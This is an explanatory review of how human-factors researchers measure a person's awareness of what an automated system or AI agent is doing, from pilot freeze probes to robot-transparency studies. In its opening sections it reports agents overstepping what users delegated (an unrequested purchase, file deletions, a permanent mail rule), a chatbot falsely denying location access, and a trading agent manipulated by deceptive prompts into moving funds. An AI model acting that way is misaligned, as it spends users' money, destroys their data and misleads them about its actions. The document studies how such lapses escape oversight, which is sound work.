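# Measuring a User's Situation Awareness of an AI Agent's Activity

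## What it means for a user to know what an agent is doing

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps by using tools such as a browser, files, email or code. The person it acts for is its user, also called its principal. Unlike a chatbot, which gives the user text to act on, an agent itself sends messages, edits files or buys goods, often while the user is busy with something else. The user then has to find out what happened. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, call this kind of knowledge situation awareness. They have tested it since the 1980s, at first mainly in pilots. Research on the users of AI agents is much newer.

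Users have already been harmed by not knowing what an agent was doing. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) sorts 695 publicly reported incidents into twelve kinds of failure. In 38 of them, people could not tell what the system was doing, had already done or planned to do next. One user asked Claude Cowork, an agent made by Anthropic, to clean up a desktop and could not see which files it was removing until a folder with some fifteen years of family photographs disappeared. In 261 incidents, the system did more than the user understood they had delegated. For example, a journalist asked OpenAI's Operator to find cheap eggs in his neighbourhood, and it bought a dozen on his card for about $31. These counts are a poor guide to how often agents fail in this way, because they include only publicly reported incidents and about two thirds involved systems with little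 autonomy, such as chatbots and voice assistants.

### An afternoon's work

Suppose a self-employed designer gives an agent access to her email, her calendar and her account at an online shop. At one o'clock she asks it to clear her inbox and deal with anything urgent, then leaves for a meeting. By five the agent has taken forty actions. Twenty-four of them only read something, such as a message or a product page. Nine filed messages into folders, and four sent short replies. The other three had lasting consequences. The agent moved a client appointment from Tuesday to Thursday, ordered two toner cartridges with the card saved in the shop account, and created a standing rule that forwards every message containing the word "invoice" to her accountant. When she gets back, she finds a summary that reads "inbox cleared, appointment moved, toner ordered, invoices taken care of."

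Perhaps the agent paused before creating the rule and sent a permission request to her phone, and she tapped "allow" during the meeting. The tap shows that the request reached her screen and that she did not refuse it, but not that she understood the rule is permanent. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners who use agents and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions on permissions, 33.6% said they skim the requests and 20.6% said they approve by default. One interviewee had approved an action, and the agent did something other than what they expected. The paper also cites an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions. A human had explicitly approved most of the actions that overreached. The survey respondents work with commands and file paths for a living, and users without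 that background are unlikely to read such requests more closely.

Watching an agent is better than approving its actions blind, but a process that looks reasonable can reassure users about a wrong answer. Most agents show a trace, an account of their steps, reasons and screenshots. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) describes small studies, with twelve participants each, of how people check the work of computer-use agents, which operate a browser or desktop through its screen as a person would. Participants who mistook a wrong answer for a right one often justified their judgment by citing the "reasonable" process the agent had followed.

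Some of what matters may also never reach the user. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) presents a benchmark on consequential choices that agents make during long tasks without pointing them out to the user, such as assumptions that fill gaps in the instructions. The designer's agent made such a choice when she asked for help with today's inbox and it set up a rule for all future mail. "Invoices taken care of" is true, but she couldn't learn about the rule from it.

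### Three levels of awareness

The usual definition of situation awareness comes from Mica Endsley, a human-factors researcher who worded it in 1988 and published the full model in 1995. The US National Academies' report *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) quotes the definition and marks its three levels. Level 1 is the perception of "the elements in the environment" within some stretch of space and time, level 2 is "the comprehension of their meaning", and level 3 is "the projection of their status in the near future".

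The designer can know about the forwarding rule at level 1 without reaching level 2 or 3. At level 1, she knows that the rule exists. At level 2, she understands that it forwards any message containing the word "invoice", including one in which a client disputes a bill and mentions private details about his finances. At level 3, she foresees that the rule will still be running in spring, when she plans to change accountants. A line in the summary reading "forwarding rule created" would give her only level 1, and she would have to work out the rest herself, with nothing in the line to prompt her.

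Critics have long complained that people use the concept of situation awareness circularly. An investigator sees a bad decision, infers that the person had lost awareness, and then explains the decision by that loss. Investigators can avoid this by measuring what the person knew separately from what the person did, and checking the person's answers against an independent record, the ground truth. For an agent, the ground truth covers what it did and what it can do. In the designer's case, much of this record already exists because the mail program, the calendar and the shop each keep their own logs and settings.

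Endsley's original model concerned one person and a situation. An AI system working in the same situation gives the person more to keep track of, so Endsley (2023), in *Supporting Human-AI Teams*, divided awareness into taskwork, agent and teamwork awareness. Hildebrandt (2026), in *Governing the Transition to Action*, describes them as awareness of the operational domain, of the AI system's behaviour and reliability, and of the coordination between human and machine. For the designer, taskwork awareness includes knowing that the client now comes on Thursday. Agent awareness includes knowing whether the agent is still running and whether it tends to misread dates in long email threads. Teamwork awareness is knowing who will answer if the client objects to the new day. Teamwork awareness is easy to overlook, and she may leave the reply to an agent that finished at five and won't check the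 inbox until she starts it again.

Endsley built this framework for people who work alongside a machine, and her views on displays reflect that. In *Supporting Human-AI Teaming*, a talk on the same framework, she separates transparency from explainability. She holds that transparent displays, which give current and prospective information, support awareness best. Explanations mostly look back, and help people build a mental model, their lasting picture of how a system works. The National Academies have a similar emphasis. Their list of what research on awareness of an AI system should consider includes its status, assignments, goals, task status, ability to perform its tasks and projected actions, along with the validity of its data and how it communicates its confidence. The list has no separate entry for completed actions. A pilot who has sat beside the automation for the whole flight may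 not need one, but the designer was away for four hours, and much of what she needs to know has already happened.

### What there is to know

It helps to distinguish four kinds of facts that a user may know about delegated work. These kinds are independent of Endsley's levels, since a person can notice a fact of almost any kind and still miss what it means.

To check whether the designer knows what the agent has done, a tester could ask her, "Which appointment did the agent move, and from which day to which?" She doesn't need to recall all forty actions, since twenty-four of them changed nothing and forgetting those matters very little. But if she missed one of the three lasting changes, there is a real gap in her knowledge, even if she could recite the other thirty-nine actions.

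Knowing what an agent is doing includes knowing what state things are in now, which can be tested with a question like "Can you still cancel the toner order?" A user could remember everything the agent did and still not know the current state, because things keep changing after the agent stops. The shop may have dispatched the parcel at half past four, or the client may have declined the Thursday appointment. A user can also know the current state without knowing what the agent did. She might see the Thursday appointment in her calendar and not know that the agent put it there.

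*What the agent is able and permitted to do.* One test question is "Could the agent place another order without asking you?" The saved card makes a purchase technically possible, but the agent's settings may or may not require her consent, and what she intended when she connected the shop account is a separate matter. Operator could buy eggs, for example, though the journalist had only wanted it to find some. Salerno and colleagues recommend that permission systems distinguish what an agent is allowed to do from what its user intended, and a test of the user's knowledge has to make the same distinction. Asking the agent is not a reliable way to find out what it can do. Wang and colleagues describe how Snapchat's chatbot My AI told a user that it had no access to their location and then named the nearest McDonald's.

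Knowing what an agent is doing includes knowing what it will do next. A tester might ask the user, "An invoice arrives tomorrow morning. What happens to it?" The correct answer is that it goes to the accountant at once, whether or not the agent is running, because the rule stays active after the session that created it ends. Pending actions can cost money. In one of the incidents that Wang and colleagues collected, an attacker got into the dashboard of a trading agent and used deceptive prompts to make it move funds. Nobody saw the queued instructions until 55.5 ether, worth about $106,200, had left the wallet. A tester can check the user's answer against a queue or a standing rule. It is harder to check her prediction of what the agent would do if she asked it tomorrow to "deal with" her inbox again, because no log contains the answer and the agent may not behave the same way twice.

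### Awareness, trust and confidence

It is easy to confuse a user's knowledge of what an agent is doing with her trust in it, which is her readiness to rely on it. She may trust the agent completely without knowing what it is doing, or know every detail because she distrusts it. Trust and awareness do affect each other. The National Academies note that trust influences how people allocate attention, and therefore what they are aware of. Their glossary also includes Endsley's automation conundrum, which holds that the more automation a system contains and the more reliable it is, the less likely its human overseers are to be aware of critical information and able to take over. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 33.6% said they had become less careful about permission requests over time. Trust scores could therefore rise while awareness falls, so a trust questionnaire cannot replace a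 test of awareness.

Confidence is how sure a person is of what they believe, and calibration is how closely that confidence matches how often they are right. The designer may be certain that the client comes on Wednesday and be wrong. People are poor at noticing this sort of error in themselves. Hildebrandt cites accident research in which operators often did not recognise that their own awareness had degraded. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) reports a preliminary study of twelve people's everyday AI use, in which users were often unaware of lapses in their oversight. Users' ratings of their own awareness are therefore primarily evidence of their confidence.

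In the survey of software practitioners, 73.0% of the 115 respondents said they fully understood their agents' behaviour, while 62.6% expressed doubt about the actions agents claimed to be taking. At least 41 people must have given both answers, but they need not be contradicting themselves. One respondent explained that they understood the technical setup and still sometimes doubted whether agents did what they claimed. "Understanding" in that answer means general knowledge of how such tools work, which differs from knowing what a particular agent did on a particular occasion. Similarly, an expert on mail filters who has not looked at the designer's settings does not know that the new rule is there. The expert would probably guess well, though, so a question that a knowledgeable person can answer without looking is a poor test of awareness.

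A good result does not show that the user knows about it. Suppose an agent orders printer cartridges for a user. If they fit her printer, the agent did well, whatever she knows. If they don't fit and she has noticed, the agent has failed, but she is aware of the failure and can cancel the order or send the parcel back. Benchmarks that score an agent's success therefore don't measure the user's awareness, and a user who accepts correct work has not shown that she would have caught incorrect work.

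Researchers have gathered evidence of users' awareness in several ways. They could question the designer while she works, using methods like those developed for pilots, to find out whether she knows at three o'clock that her Tuesday appointment has moved. After she has read the summary, they could quiz her on whether the rule will also forward next month's invoices. They could plant an error, such as making the agent order the wrong cartridges, and see whether she notices before the parcel arrives. Interviews and usage records could show whether she ever opens her list of forwarding rules when nobody is testing her, but not how she understands it.

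## Pausing the task to ask questions: the tests developed for pilots

Aircraft designers in the 1980s needed to know whether a new cockpit display helped pilots follow what was going on around them. Flight results alone couldn't show this, because a pilot may win a simulated fight by luck or lose it while knowing exactly where the enemy is. Endsley, who then worked for the aircraft maker Northrop, began stopping the simulator and asking pilots what they knew. She called her test the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT). Other researchers developed the Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM), in which an experimenter asks questions while the work continues, and the Situational Awareness Rating Technique (SART), in which pilots rate their own awareness afterwards. *Experimental Analysis and Measurement of Situation Awareness* (Garland and Endsley, 1995) collects the papers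 of a conference at which about 200 people from 12 countries discussed how well such tests work.

### How a freeze probe works

Well before anyone flies, a researcher carries out a goal-directed task analysis. The researcher asks experienced pilots what they are trying to achieve, breaks each goal into smaller ones, and asks which decisions each goal involves and what a pilot must know to make them. The questions are about goals rather than instruments because a list based on the existing displays would include only what those displays already show. For example, one of a fighter pilot's goals is to stay alive, which can involve deciding whether to turn away from an aircraft that has just appeared. The pilot needs to know where the aircraft is (level 1), whether it is a threat (level 2) and whether it will soon be close enough to fire (level 3). Endsley considers this analysis the main burden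 of using the method.

The researcher then turns each item on the list into a query. Fighter pilots may have to give their own groundspeed or say whether one of the aircraft's systems has failed. The queries that Endsley and her colleagues wrote for air traffic controllers cover all three levels. A controller has to give each aircraft's altitude, say which aircraft the weather is affecting, and name the pairs that will come too close if they stay on their current courses.

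During the test, the simulation stops at a random moment and the screens go blank. The pilot answers as many queries as possible within a fixed time, often two minutes, and then resumes flying. Pilots practise on three to five freezes beforehand. Endsley generally recommends waiting three to five minutes before the first freeze, so that the pilot can build up a picture of the situation, and leaving at least a minute between freezes. A computer picks the queries at random, because there is rarely time to ask them all. Endsley encourages pilots to guess when they are unsure, because in flight they would also act on a reasonable assumption.

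The simulator records the true situation at the moment of the freeze, and the researcher marks each answer against that record. An answer is right if it falls within a set tolerance, such as 10 miles per hour either side of the true groundspeed. A query that the pilot saw but left blank counts as wrong. The simulator has no recorded answer for many level 2 and level 3 queries, so an expert who can see all the information supplies one. The ground truth for those levels therefore depends partly on expert opinion.

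The method needs a lot of data. Endsley found that 30 to 60 answers per query for each display being compared had been enough in earlier studies. A researcher who has 30 queries and can ask ten in each freeze would need about 90 freezes per display to get 30 answers to each query.

For each query, a tester needs to record whether the answer was available to the pilot, because a wrong answer means something different if it wasn't. In a commentary on the conference, Charles Billings used Richard Pew's distinction between what a perfect observer could have learned from the available information and what the pilot actually knew. If experienced pilots regularly miss information that is on their displays, the displays present it badly or the pilots need training. If the information never reached the cockpit, no pilot could have answered, and the designers have to supply it.

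Stephen Collier and Knut Follesø described a version for the control rooms of nuclear power plants. It covers 35 plant measurements, such as the level in a pressure vessel, and has three questions about each: how it has changed recently, how it compares with normal, and how it will develop over the next few minutes. Operators answer with a direction, such as "increase", rather than a figure. The researchers count false alarms as well as missed changes, so an operator can't score well by reporting a change every time. In one of their studies, scores on the past, the present and the future did not correlate significantly with one another. The analysis used only a dozen sets of scores, but it suggests that an operator can know what has happened without knowing what comes next, which averaging the three scores would hide.

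### Live queries and self-ratings

Francis Durso and his colleagues developed SPAM for air traffic controllers. The displays stay on and the traffic keeps moving during the test. A signal alerts the controller that a question is waiting, and the controller accepts it when they have time. The experimenter then asks, for example, which of two named aircraft is lower. The delay before the controller accepts the question serves as a measure of workload, and the time from question to answer serves as a measure of awareness.

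A fast correct answer counts as awareness even if the controller looked it up on the screen. Durso reasoned that people who are following the traffic either remember a fact or know exactly where to find it, while people who have lost track have to search. The method also suits real work, where nobody can stop the aircraft. However, response times also depend on how quickly a person reads and how well the screen is laid out. Nguyen, Lim and colleagues (2018), in *A Review of Situation Awareness Assessment Approaches in Aviation Environments*, add that experts may have to write the questions as the situation unfolds, which is a heavy burden when events are unpredictable.

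SART has no questions with right answers. R. M. Taylor developed it at Farnborough, a British centre for aviation research, from aircrews' own descriptions of flights. Pilots rate ten aspects of the situation, which fall into three groups. Demand (D) covers how complex, variable and unstable the situation was. Supply (S) covers the attention the pilot had to give: alertness, concentration, division of attention and spare mental capacity. Understanding (U) covers the quality and quantity of the information and how familiar the situation was. The overall score is

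SA = U − (D − S)

Suppose a pilot rates understanding at 5 on a seven-point scale, demand at 6 and supply at 4. The score is 5 − (6 − 4) = 3. On a quieter flight, the same pilot rates demand at 2 and leaves the other ratings unchanged. The score more than doubles, to 5 − (2 − 4) = 7, although the pilot reports no better understanding.

Endsley has criticised SART for mixing workload with awareness in this way. Taylor replied that the aircrews themselves had named these factors when they described awareness. He also considered it circular to define awareness narrowly as knowledge and then accept only evidence that fits the definition. But he conceded that the formula may need revision for very low demand, when pilots become bored and complacent and their awareness falls. Taylor's approach is reasonable for finding out how a situation felt to the people in it, but Endsley's objection is stronger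 when the aim is to find out whether a pilot's beliefs are true, because a pilot can answer every SART item sincerely and be wrong about where the aircraft is.

### One descent, three results

Suppose a pilot is descending towards a busy airport. The controller has told him to level off at 8,000 feet, but his hand slipped and he set the autopilot to 6,000. He believes the aircraft will level off at 8,000. He has not memorised the next controller's radio frequency, which is on a screen in front of him. The flight feels quiet and he is at ease.

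If the simulator freezes and an experimenter asks where the aircraft will level off, the pilot answers 8,000 feet. His answer to this SAGAT query reveals a false belief that could bring him into conflict with other traffic. But he also fails a query about the radio frequency, which he would easily have read off the screen in flight.

With live queries, the pilot glances at the screen, gives the frequency within a second or two and is rightly given credit. When the experimenter asks about the altitude, he may answer from memory and be wrong, or he may check the autopilot panel first, read 6,000 and answer correctly. In the second case, SPAM would record awareness that he did not have until the question prompted him to look, and he would now correct the setting.

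On SART he would probably rate his understanding as high, because he had no reason to doubt it. Suppose instead that he had set the altitude correctly but was struggling to keep up with radio calls. He might still answer every freeze query correctly, and only his SART ratings would show that he was close to the limit of what he could handle.

### Whether freezes disturb the task

Freezing a simulation in the middle of a fight might change how a pilot flies, and so might knowing that a freeze could come. Endsley tested both possibilities with six former military fighter pilots, who averaged about 2,800 hours of military flying. They flew simulated missions against four computer-controlled aircraft. In a third of the trials, the pilots knew that there would be no freeze. In the rest, they knew that one might come, and half of those trials did freeze once, for two minutes. Over 90 trials, neither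 kills (p = .86) nor losses (p = .22) differed significantly between the conditions. Losses were slightly more frequent when the pilots knew a freeze might come but none did. The pilots told Endsley afterwards that the warning had made no difference to them.

This is weaker evidence than 90 trials would suggest. The analysis treated the trials as independent, as though a different pilot had flown each one, and an experiment with six people can easily miss a modest effect. Kills and losses are also coarse measures, because a pilot who expected questions could check his instruments in a different order and still shoot down the same number of aircraft. The result fits Endsley's earlier experiments, in which she detected no ill effect from as many as three freezes in a 15-minute trial.

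### How well the scores predict performance

If situation awareness matters, people who score higher on these tests should generally do their tasks better. *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Direct Objective Measures of Situation Awareness* (Endsley, 2021) compared how well SAGAT and SPAM scores predict performance. The two tests did about equally well, with average correlations of 0.46 for SAGAT and 0.41 for SPAM, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The review also compared the tests' sensitivity, meaning whether scores change when researchers change something that should affect situation awareness, such as a display or the pilots' training. Endsley judged SAGAT more sensitive.

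Those averages are too high, because Endsley averaged only the correlations between awareness and performance that were positive and statistically significant or nearly so. She reasoned that not every kind of awareness is relevant to every measure of performance, but she treated a correlation as relevant only if it came out as the theory predicted. Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical Significance Filtering Overestimates Effects and Impedes Falsification*, went back to 38 of the papers she had used and found 241 correlations. With all 241 included, the average across the tests fell from 0.46 to 0.29.

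The same problem affects the number of studies that seem to support the link. The National Academies cite Endsley's finding of 47 studies in which awareness predicted performance. Endsley gave a paper the full score if it reported at least one significant correlation, even if its others were not significant. Bakdash and colleagues calculated that with a true correlation of 0.29 and 24 participants, the median in their set, one test has a 41% chance of a significant result. A paper that reports three correlations, also the median, has a 79% chance of at least one. Endsley scored sensitivity by a similar rule, so SAGAT's advantage over SPAM on that measure is uncertain too.

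*The validity of situation awareness for performance* (Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar result from a larger analysis of 678 correlations in 77 papers, covering ten measures of awareness. The average correlation between awareness and performance was 0.26, so differences in awareness scores account for about 7% of the differences in performance. Plausible values for an individual result ranged from −0.15 to 0.60. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a meta-analysis of 87 studies, also describes the link with task performance as moderate.

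Probes can measure knowledge and still have only a weak link with performance, because people don't always act on what they know. Amy Pritchett, John Hansman and Eric Johnson described a simulator study in which airline crews could overhear the radio calls of other aircraft. In one situation, the calls suggested that another aircraft was still on the runway where the crew was about to land. The safe response was to break off the landing at once, but crews often asked the controller or each other about it first. In another, the controller forgot to turn the crew towards the runway. The crews' behaviour showed that they had noticed, but they were reluctant to assume that a controller had made a mistake. A freeze probe would have scored these crews as fully aware, although a record of their actions alone might have suggested that they were unaware.

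### How well self-ratings agree with probes

Self-ratings are much easier to collect than answers to freeze probes, but the evidence suggests that the two don't give the same results. For *Measuring situation awareness in command and control* (2007), Salmon, Walker and colleagues had 20 people work through part of a military planning exercise. They measured awareness with a freeze probe, a self-rating after the task and an interview about critical moments, and found no significant correlation between the three. With 20 people, though, a correlation has to reach about 0.44 to be significant, so there could still be a modest agreement. Endsley pooled many such comparisons in a 2020 meta-analysis, *The Divergence of Objective and Subjective Situation Awareness*.

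Nguyen and colleagues give good reasons to expect them to diverge. People who have missed something often don't know it. They also tend to forget the periods when they were lost, and to rate their awareness as good if the task went well. This last tendency could explain why SART scores relate to performance. Taylor reported that the scores accounted for some 30 to 40% of the variance in performance data, far more than the 7% in the 2022 meta-analysis. A pilot who fills in the scales after a fight already knows the result, so Taylor's figure may partly reflect how the fight went rather than what the pilot knew during it.

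### Objections to asking questions

Some critics say that a freeze probe tests memory. The displays are blank, so the pilot has to recall what they showed, and he may have forgotten details he had no reason to keep in mind. Endsley answers that the questions come immediately, while the situation is still fresh. In her experiments, pilots could report on it for five or six minutes into a freeze without any sign that their memories were fading. This answers the worry that pilots forget during the freeze, but it does not help a pilot who never memorised the radio frequency because it was always in view. A live query is a fairer test of facts like that. A freeze is better for detecting a pilot's mistaken belief about the altitude at which he will level off, because it gives him no chance to correct himself before he answers.

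People may also learn from the questions what to watch. A pilot who has had to give his fuel level twice will probably look at the fuel gauge more often. His score on fuel then improves while his attention to something else declines, and a researcher who asked only about fuel would miss the decline. This is why Endsley draws queries from the whole list of what a pilot must know, even when she is interested in only one part, and why she makes the timing of freezes unpredictable. In an earlier study, pilots had worked out when the freezes would come and prepared for them. Live queries are more prone to this problem because the pilot can look up the answer and keep using it. John Flach, one of the strongest critics at the 1995 conference, argued that every way of measuring the mind, including behavioural measures, affects what it measures. He recommended combining several measures so that researchers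 can separate the effects of measurement from what they are trying to measure.

Neville Stanton, Paul Salmon and their colleagues argue that testing one person at a time misses much of what a crew knows. Salmon observes in *Distributed Situation Awareness* that most models and measures deal only with individuals. The anthropologist Edwin Hutchins described an example from airline cockpits. Before landing, the crew looks up the right speeds for the aircraft's weight and sets small markers at those speeds around the airspeed dial. The pilots then only need to see whether the needle has reached a marker, so neither has to remember the speeds. A freeze probe about the landing speed could mark both pilots as unaware, even though with the dial they have everything they need.

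*Distributed situation awareness* (2009) presents an alternative in which team members hold different but compatible pictures of a situation and update them by exchanging information. Researchers using this approach diagram the information in use as a network and show who or what held each piece at each stage. The National Academies adopt Endsley's position that a team has good awareness when every member knows what his or her own job requires. If the navigator knows about a mountain but the pilot doesn't, the aircraft may hit it even though the information is in the cockpit. A network diagram is useful for tracing how the information failed to reach the pilot, but it doesn't show whether the pilot's beliefs are true. Somebody has to ask the pilot to find that out. An AI agent's log likewise doesn't show whether its user's beliefs are true, because the log can be complete even if the user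 hasn't read it.

The deepest dispute is over whether situation awareness is circular, only restating the failure it is meant to explain. Flach compared the concept to caloric, an invisible substance that scientists once thought flowed from hot objects to cold ones. Caloric seemed to explain differences in temperature but was just another name for them. In 2004, Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel went further and called situation awareness a folk model, an everyday label that sounds scientific but fits any accident after the fact and that no evidence could refute.

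Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens replied in 2008 that measures of awareness can be refuted, because they may fail to predict performance. This defence works only if researchers count the failures, and Endsley's review left most of them out. Bakdash and colleagues put back the failures that the papers had reported in detail, and found a much weaker link between awareness and performance than Endsley had. They concluded that situation awareness has only limited validity as a predictor of performance, which does not fit most current theories. They warned that even their estimate may be too high, because 14 of the papers gave no details of some results that were not significant. This leaves little support for treating a higher awareness score as proof that people will do better with a new display.

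The criticism is weaker against the answers to individual queries. If an experimenter stops the simulator and the pilot says he will level off at 8,000 feet, but the autopilot is set to 6,000, the experimenter has recorded a mistake before anything has gone wrong. The pilot would still have been mistaken even if he noticed the setting a minute later and landed safely.

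## What those tests found about people supervising automation and robots

Researchers have used the same kinds of probe to find out how handing a task to a machine and supervising it, rather than doing it oneself as a pilot does in a simulated fight, affects what a person knows. These are the controlled experiments closest to the situation of someone using an AI agent, although the machines were far simpler and the supervisors stayed at their screens.

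### What people lose when a machine decides

Human-factors researchers call a person "out of the loop" when a machine does the work and the person no longer follows it closely. In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995), Endsley and Esin Kiris studied this with a navigation task and an expert system, a program that applies rules drawn from human expertise. They compared five levels of automation, from lowest to highest: the person decided alone; the system recommended and the person decided; the system acted if the person agreed; the system acted unless the person vetoed it; and the system decided and acted by itself. Then the system failed, and people had to decide without it.

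Full automation reduced people's level 2 awareness, which is their understanding of what the facts in front of them meant for the task. They could still report the facts themselves. People with low awareness also took longer to make decisions after the automation failed. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause of the lower awareness was a shift from active to passive processing. People who watch a machine decide can skip working out what the information means, which they would have to do to make the decision themselves.

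Later authors disagree about how much the intermediate levels helped. *User Centered Design (VII)* (2021), a Chinese review of cockpit automation, says an intermediate level can make up for the awareness lost under full automation. *Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017) calls this approach only partly effective, because it improved level 1 awareness but not level 2. The Chinese review also cites a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 studies by Linda Onnasch and colleagues, which found that more automation improved performance and lowered workload, while awareness and manual skill declined.

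Doing more by hand can also reduce awareness. Nguyen and colleagues describe a simulated lunar landing in which 13 people switched between automatic and manual control. The more of the controls they had to work themselves, the less they noticed about their fuel, altitude and the terrain, because flying took up their attention.

Drivers of automated cars resemble an agent's user more closely, because they often do something else while the car drives. *When Context Dominates* (2026) links this to reduced awareness and slower responses when the driver has to take over. *Buzz Buzz* (2026) cites a 2009 study by Merat and Jamson in which drivers of a highly automated car reacted late to critical events. Merat and Jamson suspected low awareness, but also thought the drivers may have been waiting for the car's audible request to take over. A probe just before the event could help distinguish between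 these explanations, which reaction times alone can't do.

### Putting the agent's reasons and forecasts on the screen

If people understand less when a machine decides for them, showing them more about its decisions is an obvious remedy. In 2014, Jessie Chen and her colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory proposed a way to do this, the Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT) model. It sorts what an interface can show into three layers, each meant to support one of Endsley's levels of situation awareness. The first layer covers the agent's current state, goals and plans. The second covers its reasoning, and the third covers its projected outcomes, including how likely they are and how uncertain the agent's information is.

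For the designer's forwarding rule, the first layer could be "creating a rule that forwards messages containing 'invoice' to your accountant." The second could add that she had forwarded the last six invoices by hand. The third could be a warning that the rule will run until she deletes it and will also forward messages that merely mention an invoice. That would give her the facts she needs for level 3 awareness, but researchers still have to test whether users take in such facts.

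In *Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member*, Boyce, Chen and colleagues (2015) ran such a test with 45 students, who watched a simulated ground robot travel with a squad of soldiers. One group of 15 saw only four status icons for the robot's battery, mechanical condition, communications and perception, coloured green, yellow or red. A second group also saw the zones that explained changes in status, such as rough terrain or an area under shelling. The third group saw all of this plus the robot's expected status at the end of the route and a marking for uncertain information. Over six scenarios, the students answered each of eight questions 18 times.

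More information made almost no difference to the scores. On the four questions in the main comparison, the groups averaged 78%, 78% and 76%. A combined statistical test found a significant difference (p = .014), but no comparison on a single question was significant. The researchers found no significant difference between the second and third groups over six questions (p = .978).

The choice of questions partly explains this result. The third display added the robot's expected status at the end of the route and showed which information was uncertain, but none of the eight questions covered either. One question was how many times the student had stopped to answer questions, which is a fact about the experiment, not the robot. So the study shows that forecasts didn't improve students' knowledge of the present, but it didn't test whether they improved knowledge of the future.

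The groups differed very widely on one question, which asked why the robot's resources had fallen. The first group scored 31%, the second 86% and the third 79%. Boyce and colleagues rightly left this result out of the main comparison. The first group's display contained no information about causes, so the correct answer for them would have been "I don't know", and their low score doesn't measure how well they watched.

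### Better answers and worse decisions

In the experiment by Wright and colleagues, people had to act on what the agent told them. Sixty people, mostly students, each supervised a convoy of three vehicles through a simulated city. A program called RoboLeader suggested a detour whenever it had a report of danger ahead, and the participant accepted or rejected the suggestion. Over three half-hour missions it made 18 suggestions, of which six were wrong because the danger had passed. Messages from a commander contained everything participants needed to spot the wrong ones. They also had to look out for hostile figures on the vehicles' cameras, and a message of some kind arrived about every 30 seconds. (Wright and colleagues had to drop three further recruits who fell asleep.)

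Twenty participants saw only the suggestion, another twenty also saw the reason, such as a possible bomb on the route, and the last twenty saw the reason and the age of the report, such as one hour or six. The commander's messages included 18 awareness questions per mission, which participants answered while the mission continued. Six asked about people and objects around the convoy (level 1), six about the reasons for the participant's own choices (level 2) and six about what the convoy would meet next (level 3). Total scores could be negative.

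| What participants saw | Wrong suggestions accepted, out of 6 | Level 1 score | Level 2 score | Level 3 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suggestion only | 3.25 | 1.35 | 11.40 | 1.90 |
| Suggestion and reason | 1.14 | 0.10 | 13.15 | 3.85 |
| Suggestion, reason and age of report | 2.65 | 3.85 | 11.20 | 6.15 |

Without reasons, people accepted more than half of the wrong suggestions, so they would have done about as well by guessing. Reasons cut the errors by about two thirds. Adding the age of the report undid most of that gain, yet the people who saw it had the highest probe scores at levels 1 and 3. They scored significantly higher than the second group at level 1 (p = .019), and level 3 scores rose significantly from the first group to the third. Level 2 scores did not differ significantly. A researcher with only the probe scores would probably have recommended the display with report ages,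 which led to more than twice as many errors as the one without them.

Wright and colleagues suggest that the extra information was ambiguous and overwhelmed people, who then lost track of what was happening. This doesn't fit the scores well, since those participants knew more about their surroundings than anyone else. A simpler possibility is that the questions didn't cover the fact participants needed to reject a wrong detour. They had to know that the commander had already reported the danger gone, and knowing who was standing beside the road didn't help with that. Nobody told them how old a report had to be before it stopped being reliable, either, so a participant could take "one hour" as a reason to agree.

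In a second experiment, Wright and colleagues also showed participants what lay on the alternative route. With that information, access to RoboLeader's reasons had little effect on how often participants accepted wrong suggestions. Reasons seem to help most when people have little other information for judging a suggestion.

### Explanations for a teammate in Minecraft

Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues (2022), in *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming*, adapted the freeze probe to ask about the machine itself. In the video game Minecraft, a robot character gathered wood and stone and made tools while a human player built a house. A small decision tree controlled the robot, with two yes-or-no questions in a row leading to one of four outcomes.

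In the first study, 48 people watched three recordings of about ten minutes each. One had no explanation, one had a short status text such as "chop birch wood", and one showed the whole decision tree with the active branch highlighted. Every two minutes the recording stopped for nine multiple-choice questions, three for each level. At level 1, viewers had to say what the robot was doing or how much wood was in the shared chest. The level 2 questions were about the robot's abilities and reasons, such as whether it could make an axe under its current strategy or whether it considered what the human was doing. At level 3, viewers had to predict its next action or say what would get it to mine stone.

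Neither explanation improved level 1 scores, probably because viewers could already see both players' screens. Both explanations raised level 2 scores, the tree more than the text. Only the tree raised level 3 scores significantly above those of viewers with no explanation. These results are good evidence that people can use an explanation to predict a machine, but weaker evidence that they understood the robot better in general, because viewers with the tree could read many of the answers directly from it, while viewers without it had to infer them from the robot's behaviour. The level 2 questions were also true-or-false, so guessing would get about half of them right.

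The second study tested whether explanations helped people while they played. The researchers timed 30 players as they built the house with the robot under each of the three conditions, then split them by how fast each had built it alone. The 13 slower players, whom the paper calls novices, finished sooner with the status text than with no explanation, but not with the tree. The 17 faster players, the experts, took longer when they had explanations. Experts who saw only how the robot chose its actions were quicker than those who also saw how it guessed what the human was doing. Paleja and colleagues think that the experts could already anticipate what a cooperative robot would do, and that reading the explanations slowed them down.

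Still, players overall rated the robot with the tree as more intelligent and a better teammate than the one without explanations. A developer who relied on those ratings would have chosen the display that slowed the experts and did not help the novices. The researchers sensibly did not stop the game to ask questions, because interruptions could have affected the building times, but this means nobody knows whether the slower experts understood the robot better while they played.

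### Probes and self-ratings in a robot swarm

Wattearachchi, Lakshika and colleagues (2025), in *A Study on Human-Swarm Interaction*, measured awareness and performance in the same people. Each of the 31 participants used a tablet to help 20 simulated robots find a target. The robots could search by themselves but couldn't detect certain hazards, so the participant marked dangerous areas on a map and nudged robots with a swipe. Each participant did six five-minute tasks, two with each of three kinds of hazard (scattered, moving and spreading). Every task included two freeze probes of 14 questions each, for a total of 168 questions per person. Participants also filled in SART, the self-rating questionnaire, after every task.

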